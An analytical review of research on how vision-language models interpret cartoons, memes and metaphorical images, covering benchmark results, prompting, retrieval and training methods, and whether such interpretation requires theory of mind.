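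The contextual images are often ambiguous. A projector and a whiteboard could suggest either teaching or a business presentation. Ambiguity lowers everyone's scores, so it doesn't explain why people scored about 21 points higher than the models. But without questions about what the images show, we can't tell whether the models missed the objects or failed to connect them.

This dataset would be easy to turn into a paired test. To make each image, the researchers had a language model list objects associated with the concept, then gave an image generator a scene that included some of them. They could show each image twice, asking once which object it contains and once which concept it suggests, and choose the distractors for both questions by the same method. People would need to answer both sets of questions, and models would need to answer them both with and without the images. The strongest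 models of late 2026 might match people on objects and still trail them on concepts, as the claim predicts, but nobody has published that comparison.

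## What raises the scores

Another way to find out why models misread images is to test which kinds of help improve their scores. Researchers have given models written descriptions of the picture, hints about its emotion, background knowledge from the web, and extra training. A model that does much better with a description was probably missing something visible, while one that improves only when it can look things up probably lacked knowledge. But most kinds of help supply more than one thing, so the cause of a gain is rarely obvious.

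### Describing the picture in words

Yang and colleagues tested nine open models on DEEPEVAL's deeper-meaning questions in three ways: with the cartoon alone, with a description the model had written beforehand, and with a human annotator's description.

| | Cartoon alone | With its own description | With a human description |
|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 32.0% | 35.5% | 41.2% |
| CogVLM | 31.2% | 32.6% | 38.0% |
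| Qwen-VL-Chat | 28.4% | 28.2% | 34.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 27.3% | 30.8% | 30.1% |
| Fuyu-8B | 17.0% | 16.8% | 24.0% |
| Average of all nine | 24.6% | 26.4% | 30.5% |

The human descriptions raised the scores of all nine models, by 6.0 points on average. (Yang and colleagues report 4.1 points, the average gain over the models' own descriptions.) So the models were missing something visible, but that can't have been their main problem, because even with a human description they averaged only 5.5 points above chance, while people scored 93%.

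The descriptions may also have helped in ways unrelated to visual perception. The annotators wrote each description along with the cartoon's title and deeper meaning, so they knew its point and probably mentioned the details that mattered to it. The wrong options were meanings of other cartoons, so a model could sometimes find the right one by matching its words with the description.

*Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (Hessel, Marasović and colleagues, 2022) uses stronger models and a better control. It draws on the New Yorker caption contest, in which readers send in jokes for a cartoon the magazine prints each week without a caption. The study collected 704 of these cartoons and asked models to pick the caption that belonged to each one. The four wrong captions were finalists from other weeks, so they were good jokes about other cartoons. Some models saw the cartoon, while others got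 only text that gave the setting, a literal description, an explanation of what was odd about the scene, and links to relevant Wikipedia pages.

| Model | What it had to go on | Right caption |
|---|---|---|
| T5-11B | Captions only | 19.4% |
| T5-11B | Machine-written descriptions | 51.8% |
| CLIP | The cartoon | 62.3% |
| T5-11B | Human-written descriptions | 70.8% |
| GPT-4 | Human-written descriptions | 84.5% |
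| People | The cartoon | 94.0% |

With the captions alone, T5-11B did no better than the 20% expected from guessing, because the researchers had balanced the wrong captions so that captions alone wouldn't help. The II-Bench models scored 37% to 48% without the images. The most useful comparison is between the two T5-11B rows with descriptions, which differ only in the quality of the descriptions. Human descriptions added 19 points, a little under half of the gap to human performance.

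GPT-4 scored almost 14 points more than T5-11B from the same human descriptions, so the gain came from a better language model rather than better vision. In 2023, when the researchers added GPT-4, vision and interpretation were limiting models to a similar degree.

The descriptions helped very little with another task, which was to pick the caption the public had rated funnier from two written for the same cartoon. T5-11B scored 59.4% from the captions alone, 60.3% with machine descriptions and 62.3% with human ones, against 83.7% for people. Knowing what is in the picture is often enough to match a caption to a cartoon, but T5-11B needed something that neither kind of description provided to tell which joke was funnier.

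Hessel and colleagues also had GPT-4 explain the jokes, again from human descriptions. Crowdworkers preferred a human explanation in 67.7% of pairs, where 50% would mean no overall preference. When all three judges preferred the human explanation, GPT-4 had usually got the scene wrong. In one cartoon, two cavepeople in a hole look at a caveman in a cave, and one of them says they are "not a big fan of modern architecture". GPT-4 thought the hole was the modern architecture. It misjudged which part of the scene the joke was about, which was not a perception error because GPT-4 had only read a description of the cartoon.

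*Which LLMs Get the Joke?* tests whether models understand humor without requiring them to interpret images. In its benchmark, HumorBench, models read a neutral text description of a cartoon with its caption and explain the joke. GPT-4o then checks each explanation against one to three points that a correct explanation must include, 499 points in all. OpenAI's o3, the best model of mid-2025, covered 87.5% of them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 each covered about 80%. Since the models saw no images, visual errors can't explain the points they missed. The true scores are probably somewhat lower, because GPT-4o passed 15% of the explanations that human experts had failed.

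HumorBench has no human score and no version with images, so it doesn't show how much lower models score when they work from an image instead of text. *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist* uses the five-caption matching task with the cartoon itself. Testing the same 2026 models on both the cartoons and human descriptions of them would show how much of the earlier difficulty with reading images remains. The difference may well be small by now.

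*I Came, I Saw, I Explained* (2026) tests whether models can detect figurative meaning in memes when either the image or the text is missing. In two collections of memes, every model except Gemma-4B was substantially worse at detecting metaphor when either the image or the text was removed. In one of the collections, removing the text hurt detection of allusion and exaggeration more than removing the image did. How much a model depends on seeing well therefore varies with the kind of meaning, so a single figure for the effect of perception on scores would be misleading.

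### Hints and step-by-step prompts

The hints and step-by-step prompts in the II-Bench and CII-Bench experiments were a cheaper form of help. (Researchers call step-by-step prompting "chain-of-thought".) These are the average changes from the standard prompt, calculated from the scores in the two papers:

| Added to the prompt | II-Bench | Models that improved | CII-Bench | Models that improved |
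|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | +1.1 points | 16 of 20 | +0.7 points | 12 of 18 |
| Domain | −0.2 points | 7 of 20 | +0.4 points | 11 of 18 |
| Rhetorical device | −0.3 points | 5 of 20 | −1.1 points | 5 of 18 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | −3.7 points | 3 of 20 | −2.8 points | 2 of 18 |

Only the emotion hint helped on both benchmarks. Liu and colleagues conclude from this that models misread images because they lack "sufficient emotional understanding" of them. They also describe the domain and rhetoric hints as helpful, though both slightly lowered the average II-Bench score.

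Zhang and colleagues give a simpler explanation for the CII-Bench result, which is that models can eliminate answers. A model told that the candle comic is negative doesn't need the picture to rule out the two answers that praise the attempt.

A rough calculation suggests that elimination could account for the whole gain on II-Bench. The 20 models averaged 63.3%, which by the usual correction means that they guessed on about 44% of the questions. Suppose the hint rules out two of the six options whenever the label is positive or negative, which is the case for 44% of the test questions, and rules out nothing when it is neutral. A guess among four options instead of six is right 8.3 points more often, so the expected gain is

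0.44 × 0.44 × 8.3 ≈ 1.6 points

The actual gain was 1.1. The assumption about two options is a guess, but it shows how little of the gain is left for emotional understanding to explain. Neither team ran a direct test, which would be to give the same hint to a model that can't see the image. If that model gained as much as the others, Zhang and colleagues would be right.

Step-by-step reasoning lowered most scores, for reasons that seem to differ between the benchmarks. On II-Bench, much of the drop came from badly formatted answers. BLIP-2 FLAN-T5-XXL lost 15.3 points, while its share of unreadable responses rose by 15.8 points, enough to explain the entire drop. On CII-Bench, most models gave fewer unreadable answers when they reasoned first. Zhang and colleagues found that models whose scores fell had often abandoned a correct answer because they read too much into the picture.

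GPT-4o was the only model that improved on both benchmarks, by 3.1 points on II-Bench and 0.8 on CII-Bench. Newer models are trained to reason, and a little reasoning seems to help them with jokes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on HumorBench rose from 80.4% to 83.6% when it could think for up to 1,024 tokens, but fell again when the limit was higher. OpenAI's reasoning models and Qwen Plus generally improved with more thinking. It's unclear why Claude didn't, especially as it rarely reached the limit.

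### Supplying background knowledge

Zhang and Niu start from the idea that models fail because of missing context. Let Androids Dream (LAD), their method for supplying it, requires no training. They express the problem as a formula, in which x is the image, y is its implication and c is a piece of background knowledge, such as a convention or a news event:

p(y | x) = Σ_c p(y | x, c) · p(c | x)

In words, the chance that a model arrives at a given interpretation depends on which background knowledge the picture brings to mind and on what the model makes of the picture given that knowledge. Take the candle comic, with invented numbers. Suppose a model thinks of satirical comics about foolish people with probability 0.4 and of inspirational comics about perseverance with probability 0.6. With the first convention in mind it chooses a satirical reading 90% of the time, and with the second 10%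 of the time. Its overall chance of choosing satire is

0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.42

If something reminds it of the first convention, its chance rises to 0.9, although its ability to interpret the comic hasn't changed. Zhang and Niu use the formula only to organise their thinking, and LAD doesn't estimate either probability. It works in three stages:

1. **Perception.** The model describes the image in a paragraph and reduces the description to seven keywords, which cover emotion, domain and rhetoric.
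2. **Search.** The model writes five questions about what combinations of the keywords might mean. For each question it rates its confidence from 1 to 5. It generally answers from memory if the rating is above 3 and searches the web otherwise. It then ranks the five answers, keeps the best three and condenses them into a short summary.
3. **Reasoning.** The model gets the image again, together with the description, keywords and summary, and answers the question.

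LAD raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 63.5% to 81.2% on the full II-Bench test set and from 35.6% to 53.8% on CII-Bench. These are by far the largest gains reported on either full benchmark without training the model. They don't show which stage of LAD was responsible, because Zhang and Niu ran ablations only on S100, which has 50 questions per language.

| | GPT-4o-mini, English | GPT-4o-mini, Chinese | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, English | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Chinese |
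|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 44% | 42% | 46% | 40% |
| Ordinary step-by-step prompt | 50% | 42% | 46.7% | 42.0% |
| LAD's instructions in a single prompt | Not run | Not run | 43.3% | 42.0% |
| Perception and reasoning stages | 68% | 44% | 54.7% | 44.0% |
| All three stages, no web | Not run | Not run | 56.7% | 44.7% |
| All three stages, with web | 74% | 52% | 64% | 46% |

Of the 30 points GPT-4o-mini gained in English, 24 came before any search, when the model had only its own description and keywords to work from. About half of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's English gain also came before any search, and most of the rest came from the web. In Chinese, where lack of cultural knowledge ought to matter, web access added only 1.3 points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. These splits are very rough, since the 7.3 points the web added in English amount to fewer than four questions.

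Describing the image first may help in LAD because the model does it before it sees the question or the options, so a tempting wrong option can't influence the description. The instructions alone don't explain the gain, because they did nothing for Qwen2.5-VL-7B when Zhang and Niu put them in a single prompt. The keywords for emotion, domain and rhetoric probably don't explain it either. Liu and colleagues gave models the same three kinds of information, from human annotators, and it raised scores by about a point at best.

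Some of the gain may also come from how answers were formatted. Zhang and Niu's software looked for LAD's answers inside a pair of tags, but for the baseline models' answers after the word "Answer". If GPT-4o-mini sometimes failed to use that format, its baseline of 44% is too low. Zhang and Niu don't report how many answers were unreadable in either case.

Another weakness is that a web search could turn up a page that discusses the same image. Zhang and Niu acknowledge this risk, even though LAD never sends the image, question or options to the search engine and they excluded the benchmarks' own pages from the results. A model that finds an explanation of a cartoon has looked up the answer, which isn't quite the same as learning the relevant convention.

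The missing-context explanation is also hard to disprove, because the term covers both facts that a model never learned and conventions that it knows but doesn't use. In one of Zhang and Niu's examples, a comic about a princess and a frog, GPT-4o-mini first answered that love is not all-powerful. With an ordinary step-by-step prompt, it recalled the fairy tale in which the frog turns into a prince, and answered that princesses can transform frogs. With LAD, it correctly answered that fairy tales don't always come true. The model had already recalled the right story in the second attempt, so its mistake there was failing to recognize how the cartoonist was using it.

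Two controls would make the diagnosis easier to test, and Zhang and Niu list both among the experiments they didn't run. One is to give the model the search summary for a different image. If scores still rose, the content of the summary wouldn't matter. The other is to replace the summary with correct labels from human annotators, which would show how much a model's scores could improve with better context.

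### Training on true-or-false questions

In MetaphorStar, Zhang, Niu and Li changed the models themselves. Their main training set was 984 true-or-false statements about 100 II-Bench images. For each statement, the model writes five attempts, in which it describes the image, analyses the implication and gives an answer. Each attempt then earns a reward:

R = α · R_acc + (1 − α) · R_format

R_acc is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, R_format depends on whether the attempt has the required tags, and α is 0.5, so the two parts count equally. Nothing in the reward depends on whether the reasoning makes sense. The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each attempt with the other four:

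A_i = (r_i − mean of the five rewards) / (standard deviation of the five rewards)

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage A_i more likely and those with a negative one less likely, while limiting how much the model can change at each step. Suppose the statement is that the candle comic praises perseverance, which is false. The model correctly calls it false in three of five attempts, and all five have the right tags. If correct tags score 1, the rewards are 1, 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5. Their mean is 0.8 and their standard deviation is about 0.24, so each right answer has an advantage of about +0.8 and each wrong one about −1.2.

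If all five attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that statement. GRPO can therefore only strengthen what the model already does some of the time.

After this training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose from 46% to 74% on the 50 English multiple-choice questions in S100, a gain of 14 right answers, which is too many to attribute to chance. With LAD, the same model scored 64% on the same questions. The 3B and 32B versions each gained 16 points, to 64% and 78%.

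These gains are hard to reconcile with the claim in the MetaphorStar abstract that current models lack theory of mind and the other abilities the task demands. A model seems unlikely to acquire a missing ability to reason about other minds from 984 statements marked only right or wrong. In the paper's introduction, Zhang, Niu and Li suggest instead that the necessary reasoning is already in the models but remains "dormant".

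Their experiment with less data supports the second view. The 7B model reached 64% with the smallest training set, gaining 18 of the 28 points. The size of that set is unclear. Zhang, Niu and Li give it as 0.1k images, but they give the size of the main set as 1k images in that comparison and 100 images elsewhere. If the figures in the comparison are numbers of statements rather than images, the smallest set covered only about ten pictures. A model can't learn much about culture or cartoonists from ten pictures, but it can learn to look at a picture carefully and finish with a readable answer.

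With the largest training set, nearly 14 times the size of the main one, the score on true-or-false sets rose from 70% to 84% and the score on open answers rose from 3.22 to 3.48. Multiple choice stayed at 74%, so at least some of what the model learned from the extra data was specific to judging statements.

The results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, a much weaker model, show the limits of the method. The same training raised its score from 16% to 34% on multiple choice and from 0% to 6% on the true-or-false sets. The model may have had too little latent ability for the training to bring out.

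Another minor concern is that some test images may also have been used in training. Zhang, Niu and Li write that the two sets of images don't overlap, but they also write that II-Bench has 1,434 images, when it has 1,222 images and 1,434 questions. If they split the data by question, an image with two questions could be in both sets. That would hardly affect the model trained on 100 images, but it could inflate the score of the model trained on the largest set.

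### Whether the training carries over to other tasks

Zhang, Niu and Li also claim that learning to interpret images improves visual reasoning in general. Their most striking evidence is the 32B model's gain of 16.2 points on MMMU, a benchmark of exam and textbook questions. The gain is large because the model's score before training was unusually low, and its score after training is unremarkable.

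| | 3B | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU before training | 42.3 | 42.0 | 33.6 |
| MMMU after training | 45.1 | 48.8 | 49.8 |
| Average of nine other reasoning scores, before | 22.5 | 31.4 | 38.6 |
| Average of nine other reasoning scores, after | 22.9 | 34.0 | 39.9 |

Before training, the 32B model supposedly did worse on MMMU than much smaller models. Yet it beat the 7B model on eight of the nine other reasoning scores, often by more than ten points, and tied it at zero on the ninth. A weakness on MMMU alone would be very odd, so it is more likely that the baseline score is wrong, perhaps because the 32B model wrote answers that the scoring software couldn't read. If so, training that rewards correct formatting would raise the score without improving the model's reasoning.

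Without MMMU, the 32B model's average reasoning gain falls from 2.9 points to 1.4. The evidence of improvement is stronger for the 7B model, which improved on all ten reasoning scores, gaining 6.2 points on a mathematics test with diagrams and 5.2 on a test of finding small details in images. On 14 tests of general image understanding, none of the three models' average scores changed by more than 0.3 points.

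Even if the 7B gains are real, they might have little to do with metaphor. One test would be to train the same model on 984 true-or-false statements about ordinary photographs. If it improved just as much, the benefit would come from practice at checking statements against pictures. LAD also raised GPT-4o-mini's MMMU score from 59.4% to 62.4% without search and to 67.9% with it, so help designed for metaphors can be useful on questions without any.

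The HumorBench results show an effect in the opposite direction, from mathematics and science to cartoons. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from its V3 model to reason, using only mathematical, scientific and similar problems. On the 100 points that models most often missed, R1-Zero scored 51.2% and V3 scored 39.6%. R1, whose training also included other kinds of text, scored the same as R1-Zero. If practice at mathematics helps with cartoons and vice versa, a good part of what models were missing must be a general skill, such as working through several steps without losing track.

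### What nobody has tried

None of these experiments gave models information about what the artist or anyone depicted believes or wants. The emotion hint comes closest, because a label such as "negative" often implies that the artist disapproves. If models misread images mainly because they couldn't tell whether an artist approved or disapproved, the hint should have helped far more than it did. This is some evidence against the simplest version of the theory-of-mind diagnosis, but little evidence about whether models miss subtler intentions, which a one-word label can't convey.

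The hardest HumorBench cartoons could have been informative too. The researchers print ten of them and give success rates for eight. About half of those eight depend on what a character thinks or is up to:

| Point that models had to explain | Share of models that did |
|---|---|
| To two sharks, a swimmer is the groceries | 40% |
| A man should know that the egg he is sitting on isn't his | 27% |
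| A woman is cheating on her partner, a snow globe, with a snowman | 17% |
| Santa has made an improper advance to an elf | 0% |
| A huge figure is a balloon for the Macy's parade | 40% |
| "Bedtime routine" also means a comedian's routine | 33% |
| A picture on a man's forehead is a tattoo of his girlfriend | 20% |
| "Through the roof" is meant literally | 20% |

The first four examples scored slightly lower than the last four, but eight hand-picked examples can't establish a pattern. The researchers checked whether wordplay, cultural references or shocking humour were more common among the hard points than in the whole set, and found only small differences. They didn't run the same check on points about what a character thinks, though it would take an afternoon with the existing data.

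A better experiment would give models different kinds of hints. For the candle comic, one hint could be that the person sincerely believes the feather will work, and another of equal length could be that a feather is too light to smother a flame. If hints about beliefs helped more across many images than hints about physical or cultural facts, that would be the first direct sign that the difficulty for models lies in inference about minds.

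## Whether interpreting an image requires theory of mind

A viewer of the candle comic could think about the minds of both the character, who seems to believe that the feather will work, and the cartoonist, who wants to make a point. In the introduction to the II-Bench paper, Liu and colleagues write that models must "infer the deeper meanings the creators intend to express". Philosophers have long argued that understanding a message means recognising its maker's intention. Most experiments with cartoons, however, concern the characters' minds.

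### Meaning as a recognised intention

The philosopher Paul Grice argued in a 1957 article, "Meaning", that to mean something is to intend to affect an audience, partly through the audience's recognition of that intention. In one of his examples, a man wants Mr X to know that Mr Y has been too familiar with Mrs X. If he shows Mr X a photograph of the two, Mr X can learn this from it whether or not he works out why he is being shown it. If the man draws the scene instead, the drawing proves nothing by itself, and Mr X learns something from it only if he realises that the man is trying to tell him something. Grice concluded that only the drawing has meaning in his sense. Cartoons and posters are much more like the drawing than the photograph.

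*At the heart of human communication* (Bambini and Lecce, 2025) explains that Grice also separated what a sentence means from what a speaker means by it. *Why Pragmatics and Theory of Mind Do Not (Completely) Overlap* (Bosco, Tirassa and Gabbatore, 2018) gives the example of "What a wonderful day!", which is sincere in sunshine and ironic in cold rain. The candle comic is similarly ambiguous, since its panels could express admiration or mockery.

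Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson developed Grice's idea into relevance theory. In this theory, an audience treats words or pictures as clues and looks for an interpretation that makes them worth attending to. A reader doesn't expect someone to draw several panels just to report that a feather can't put out a candle, so the reader looks for a further point. In 2002, Sperber and Wilson proposed that the ability to interpret what people say is a specialised part of theory of mind.

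If they are right, interpreting any cartoon or poster requires theory of mind, and so does understanding a request to pass the salt. The claim in the II-Bench paper would then be true but not very informative. Zhang, Niu and Li use it in the MetaphorStar paper to explain why models do worse on implication than on surface content, but it couldn't explain that by itself.

### Metaphor, irony and false beliefs

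The best-known test of theory of mind is the false-belief task. A child sees a character put an object somewhere and leave, then sees someone else move it, and has to say where the character will look for the object. In a second-order version, the child has to say what one character thinks another believes.

Relevance theory predicts which kinds of language people should understand if they succeed on theory-of-mind tasks. Understanding a metaphor takes first-order theory of mind, because the listener has to grasp the thought that the speaker is loosely expressing. Understanding irony takes second-order theory of mind, because an ironic remark expresses an attitude to a thought that the speaker attributes to someone. A simile can be taken literally, so it should need neither.

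Francesca Happé tested these predictions in 1993 with 18 people with autism, aged 9 to 28. According to *Reasoning on Figurative Language*, she divided them into three groups by their performance on first- and second-order theory-of-mind tasks and asked them to complete sentences with synonyms, similes and metaphors. She linked success on first-order tasks to understanding metaphors, and success on second-order tasks to understanding irony.

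This is the most direct support for the claim that non-literal meaning requires theory of mind, but the groups averaged only six people, and understanding a false-belief story also takes language. In 2005, Courtenay Norbury gave similar tasks to 94 children aged 8 to 15 and also measured their knowledge of word meanings. Passing the first-order tasks did not guarantee that a child understood metaphors, and knowledge of word meanings predicted success with metaphors better than passing those tasks did. *Reasoning on Figurative Language* summarizes the result as showing that theory of mind is necessary but not sufficient. Some later researchers argued that people with autism can do such language tasks without theory of mind.

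Bambini and Lecce summarise a meta-analysis that found a link between understanding metaphors and theory of mind in middle childhood, which faded towards the age of 10. A weakness with metaphors is therefore poor evidence of a weakness in theory of mind, at least in older children. Older children may still use theory of mind to understand metaphors, but if nearly all of them have enough of it, the remaining differences between them may no longer affect their scores.

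The same meta-analysis also found a bigger role for theory of mind in metaphors about mental traits than in those about physical ones. *Figurative Archive*, a collection of metaphors for researchers, includes both kinds, with ratings from 53 Italian speakers. The physical metaphor "Some singers are nightingales" describes how people sound, while the mental metaphor "Some pupils are hurricanes" describes what they are like. A poster that shows the Earth as a melting ice cream is a physical metaphor by this standard, and a viewer can understand it by knowing about heat.

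### When a test of theory of mind is also a test of irony

Psychologists use "pragmatics" for the ability to understand what people mean in context, beyond the literal meaning of their words. Bosco and colleagues argue that researchers have often confused pragmatics with theory of mind by using the same tasks to measure both.

Their main example is the Strange Stories test, a standard measure of advanced theory of mind that uses 24 short stories. In one, Ann's mother has spent a long time cooking Ann's favourite meal, but Ann keeps watching television and doesn't say thank you. Her mother says crossly, "That is what I call politeness!" The questions are whether what she says is true and why she says it. A child who answers well may understand what the mother feels, know how people use sarcasm, or both. If researchers find that scores on the test correlate with understanding irony, the finding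 is partly circular, because the test includes irony.

The benchmark papers repeat this problem with pictures. A model that misses the mockery in the candle comic has failed at pragmatics, but calling that a failure of theory of mind assumes the two are the same.

Researchers who measured the two abilities separately got inconsistent results. In one study of people with schizophrenia, success at arranging picture cards into a false-belief story predicted understanding of irony but not of metaphor. In a similar study, theory of mind was associated with understanding of metaphor but not of irony. In a study of children, first-order theory of mind helped explain how well they handled deceit but not irony, and second-order theory of mind explained neither. The last result is hard to reconcile with Happé's link between irony and second-order theory of mind.

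Some people also seem to have one ability without the other. Bosco and colleagues cite two studies in which many patients with schizophrenia had trouble with pragmatics but no sign of trouble with theory of mind. Other researchers have found people with bulimia or alcoholism who had trouble with theory of mind but not with pragmatics. These cases suggest that the two abilities are separate, but a patient with a mild theory-of-mind deficit might still pass a simple false-belief test. Bambini and Lecce describe a newer study of seven clinical groups, in which the link between the two abilities was moderate overall, stronger in schizophrenia and Parkinson's disease, and negligible in some other conditions.

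*Reviving pragmatic theory of theory of mind* argues that pragmatics and theory of mind are too fused to separate. *Pragmatics partially segregated from Theory of Mind* (2025) offers evidence against this from scans of people at rest, in which the brain networks for the two abilities were partly distinct. These networks could still work together whenever someone looks at a cartoon, so the scans don't settle whether interpreting the cartoon requires both abilities.

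### Meaning through shared codes

The French critic Roland Barthes's account of pictures relies much less on anyone's mental states. In "Rhetoric of the Image" (1964), he analysed an advertisement for Panzani pasta, in which packets, a tin, tomatoes, onions and peppers spill out of a string bag. These objects are the picture's denotation, or what it literally shows. The picture also has connotations, meanings that viewers get from shared cultural codes. The open bag suggests a return from the market, and the vegetables and the yellow, green and red colours suggest Italy.

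Barthes pointed out that the Italian connotation depends on French stereotypes, and that Italians would hardly notice it. A viewer can therefore understand it by knowing those stereotypes, without asking what the advertiser was thinking. Barthes still considered the meaning sure to be deliberate, and he chose an advertisement for that reason.

The II-Bench and CII-Bench answer keys fit this account rather well. They record students' readings, so a model is marked correct for knowing what such images mean to people like the annotators. Zhong, Wang and colleagues use Barthes's word in *VCU-Bridge*, calling the task "visual connotation understanding". They attribute the difficulty, without mentioning minds, to models treating details and high-level concepts in isolation.

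Codes often leave several meanings open, which is the weakness of a purely code-based account. A person failing repeatedly can stand for foolishness or for perseverance. For Grice, the viewer chooses between these meanings by considering what the cartoonist meant. A follower of Barthes could answer that the viewer relies on another code, such as the convention that comics with absurd tools are satirical. Both accounts predict the same interpretation of a typical comic. They predict different ones only when the artist breaks with convention, for example by drawing a sincere tribute to a fool, and then a viewer would need to know something about that artist.

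### Cartoons that depend on a character's beliefs

For more than 25 years, psychologists have sorted cartoons by whether understanding them requires theory of mind. *Reading the mind in cartoons and stories* (Gallagher, Happé and colleagues, 2000) reports brain scans of people reading stories and looking at cartoons. Some of the cartoons required theory of mind, and the others were physical jokes that people could understand without thinking about minds. The stories and cartoons that involved theory of mind both activated the medial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead.

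*A Theory of Mind investigation into the appreciation of visual jokes*, a study of schizophrenia, used 31 cartoons in which a character is ignorant, mistaken or deceived, and 32 slapstick or behavioural ones. Slapstick is an imperfect comparison because a viewer has less to work out. A difference in results between the two sets could therefore come from the amount of reasoning rather than the need to think about minds.

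Samson, Zysset and Huber (2008), in *Cognitive humor processing*, used closer comparisons. Five raters sorted 200 wordless cartoons, and the researchers kept only those that at least four raters put in the same group. The final set had 30 of each type:

- **Visual puns**, in which one shape stands for two things. In one example, a diagonal line is the sea because of a shark's fin and a mountain because of a pair of skis.
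- **Semantic cartoons**, in which the joke comes from the meaning of the scene. In one, a patient has died, and an angel flies away across the heart monitor.
- **Theory-of-mind cartoons**, in which a character doesn't know something. In one, a man knows what is about to happen to a woman, but she doesn't.

Seventeen people in a brain scanner saw each cartoon for six seconds and pressed a button to say whether they understood it. They said they understood about 85% of each type of cartoon. Theory-of-mind cartoons produced more activity than visual puns in three areas that researchers associate with thinking about minds: the medial prefrontal cortex, the precuneus and the temporo-parietal junction.

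The contrast with semantic cartoons was weaker. Theory-of-mind cartoons did not produce more activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, but they still did in the precuneus and the temporo-parietal junction. Semantic cartoons activated these two regions more than puns did, so this looks more like a difference of degree than a sharp division. It is also unclear how much of the activity reflects thought about minds, since Samson and colleagues themselves connect the temporo-parietal junction with resolving the oddity in any kind of joke.

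The results count against the view that all humour makes equal demands on theory of mind. They are less relevant to Grice's theory. If viewers worked out what the cartoonist meant every time, the resulting brain activity would occur with all three types of cartoon and mostly cancel out when researchers compared them. The experiment could therefore detect thoughts about the characters but easily miss thoughts about the artist.

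*Temporo-parietal and fronto-parietal lobe contributions to theory of mind and executive control* (Chan and Lavallee, 2015) found a similar pattern with verbal jokes. Jokes that require the listener to infer a missing link activated areas associated with theory of mind, but the paper does not report this for jokes built on exaggeration or ambiguity.

People's own explanations are more revealing than the scans. Samson (2012), in *The influence of empathizing and systemizing on humor processing*, asked 33 people to explain 15 of these cartoons, five of each type. She and a second rater then checked whether the explanations were correct and whether they mentioned a mistaken or missing belief. Converting her averages into shares of all 165 explanations per type gives these figures:

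| Cartoon type | Correct explanation | Mentioned a mistaken or missing belief |
|---|---|---|
| Visual puns | 79% | 1% |
| Semantic cartoons | 75% | 9% |
| Theory-of-mind cartoons | 44% | 50% |

People almost never mentioned mistaken beliefs when explaining puns, and seldom did for semantic cartoons. Even for cartoons that were supposed to require understanding a mistaken belief, they mentioned one only half the time, although they said they understood over 90% of these cartoons. Perhaps they used the character's belief without mentioning it. Or perhaps they enjoyed something else about the cartoons, since they found the ones they explained wrongly only slightly less funny, a difference that could be due to chance.

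The explanations also varied with the person giving them. Samson had chosen 17 people who scored high on a questionnaire about empathy and low on one about interest in systems, and 16 with the opposite profile. The first group mentioned mistaken beliefs in 64% of their explanations of theory-of-mind cartoons, and the second in 36%. Yet the two groups reported understanding the cartoons about equally often. Nearly all of the first group were women and nearly all of the second were men, so the cause of the difference is uncertain. Still, two people can both feel that they understand the same cartoon while relying on theory of mind to different degrees.

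### A logo, a poster and a comic

Three examples show how much the answer depends on the image and on what counts as understanding it.

One logo in II-Bench forms a clock out of the letters of the word "clock". A viewer can fully explain this visual pun by saying which letters make up which parts of the clock, without attributing a mental state to anyone.

The poster comes from the environment section of CII-Bench. One of the six answer options is that it expresses deep concern about pollution and reminds viewers not to neglect nature while developing industry. Although this wording seems to describe the designer's mind, the same message could be stated without any mental state, as "Industry is damaging nature". A model could also choose the option from the genre alone, as the text-only models may have done.

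The comic is one of Samson's theory-of-mind cartoons. A patient is talking to a therapist and believes the therapist is listening, but the therapist is busy with something else. By Samson's definition, getting the joke requires recognising the patient's false belief, which takes first-order theory of mind.

The order of theory of mind rises if the viewer also has to think about the designer. "The designer wants viewers to worry about pollution" is second-order, because the designer's wish is about the viewers' feelings. On a literal reading of Grice, the viewer must also understand that the designer wants viewers to recognise this wish, which adds two more levels.

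| Image | To state the message | To state what the maker wants viewers to notice or feel | To satisfy Grice's full definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock logo | None | Second order | Fourth order |
| Pollution poster | None | Second order | Fourth order |
| Therapist comic | First order | Third order | Fifth order |

The last column is hard to believe as a description of how viewers think, because children communicate long before they can pass second-order tests, let alone fourth-order ones. Defenders of Grice can reply that people recognise communicative intentions automatically, without working through each level. This is one reason Sperber and Wilson proposed a specialised ability for recognising them. But if the process is automatic and specialised, ordinary tests of theory of mind may not measure it, and a model could do well on those tests but recognise communicative intentions poorly,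 or the reverse.

The first column is more useful for a benchmark because it differs between images, though the right order still depends on the question. If the question about the therapist comic were "What does this satirise?", a model could answer "professionals who don't pay attention" from the therapist's behaviour alone. It would be harder to explain why the patient keeps talking without considering what the patient believes.

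### Where the benchmark papers got the claim

In the II-Bench paper, the sentence saying that the task requires theory of mind has six citations, four of them to papers about humour, sarcasm or deeper meaning. Desai and colleagues (2022) had models explain sarcastic posts that combine text and images. Hessel and colleagues studied New Yorker captions. Yang and colleagues introduced DEEPEVAL in a paper that doesn't mention theory of mind. Shanshan Zhong and colleagues (2024) worked on generating creative humour. The researchers found these tasks hard for models, but none of the four papers tests whether theory of mind is the reason.

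The other two, both from 2024, do test theory of mind, but in text. Street and colleagues tested higher-order theory of mind, and Strachan and colleagues gave language models and people a set of standard tests. Some of these standard tests are about irony and indirect requests, so they mix pragmatics with theory of mind in the way that Bosco and colleagues warn against. In the CII-Bench paper, Zhang and colleagues cite the same six papers and add one by Horvitz and colleagues (2024) about using language models to make humour datasets. Neither team cites the psychologists' cartoon experiments for the claim, though those are the closest evidence for it.

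Of the six papers that both teams cite, only Street and colleagues' has "higher-order" in its title. Liu and colleagues cite it for higher-order perception, but, as noted earlier, they use that phrase for grasping emotion and deep meaning, not for nested mental states. Neuroscientists use "higher-order" differently. For Samson and colleagues, "higher order visual areas" are brain regions that handle later stages of visual processing. One of these regions was more active for visual puns than for semantic cartoons, although puns need theory of mind least.

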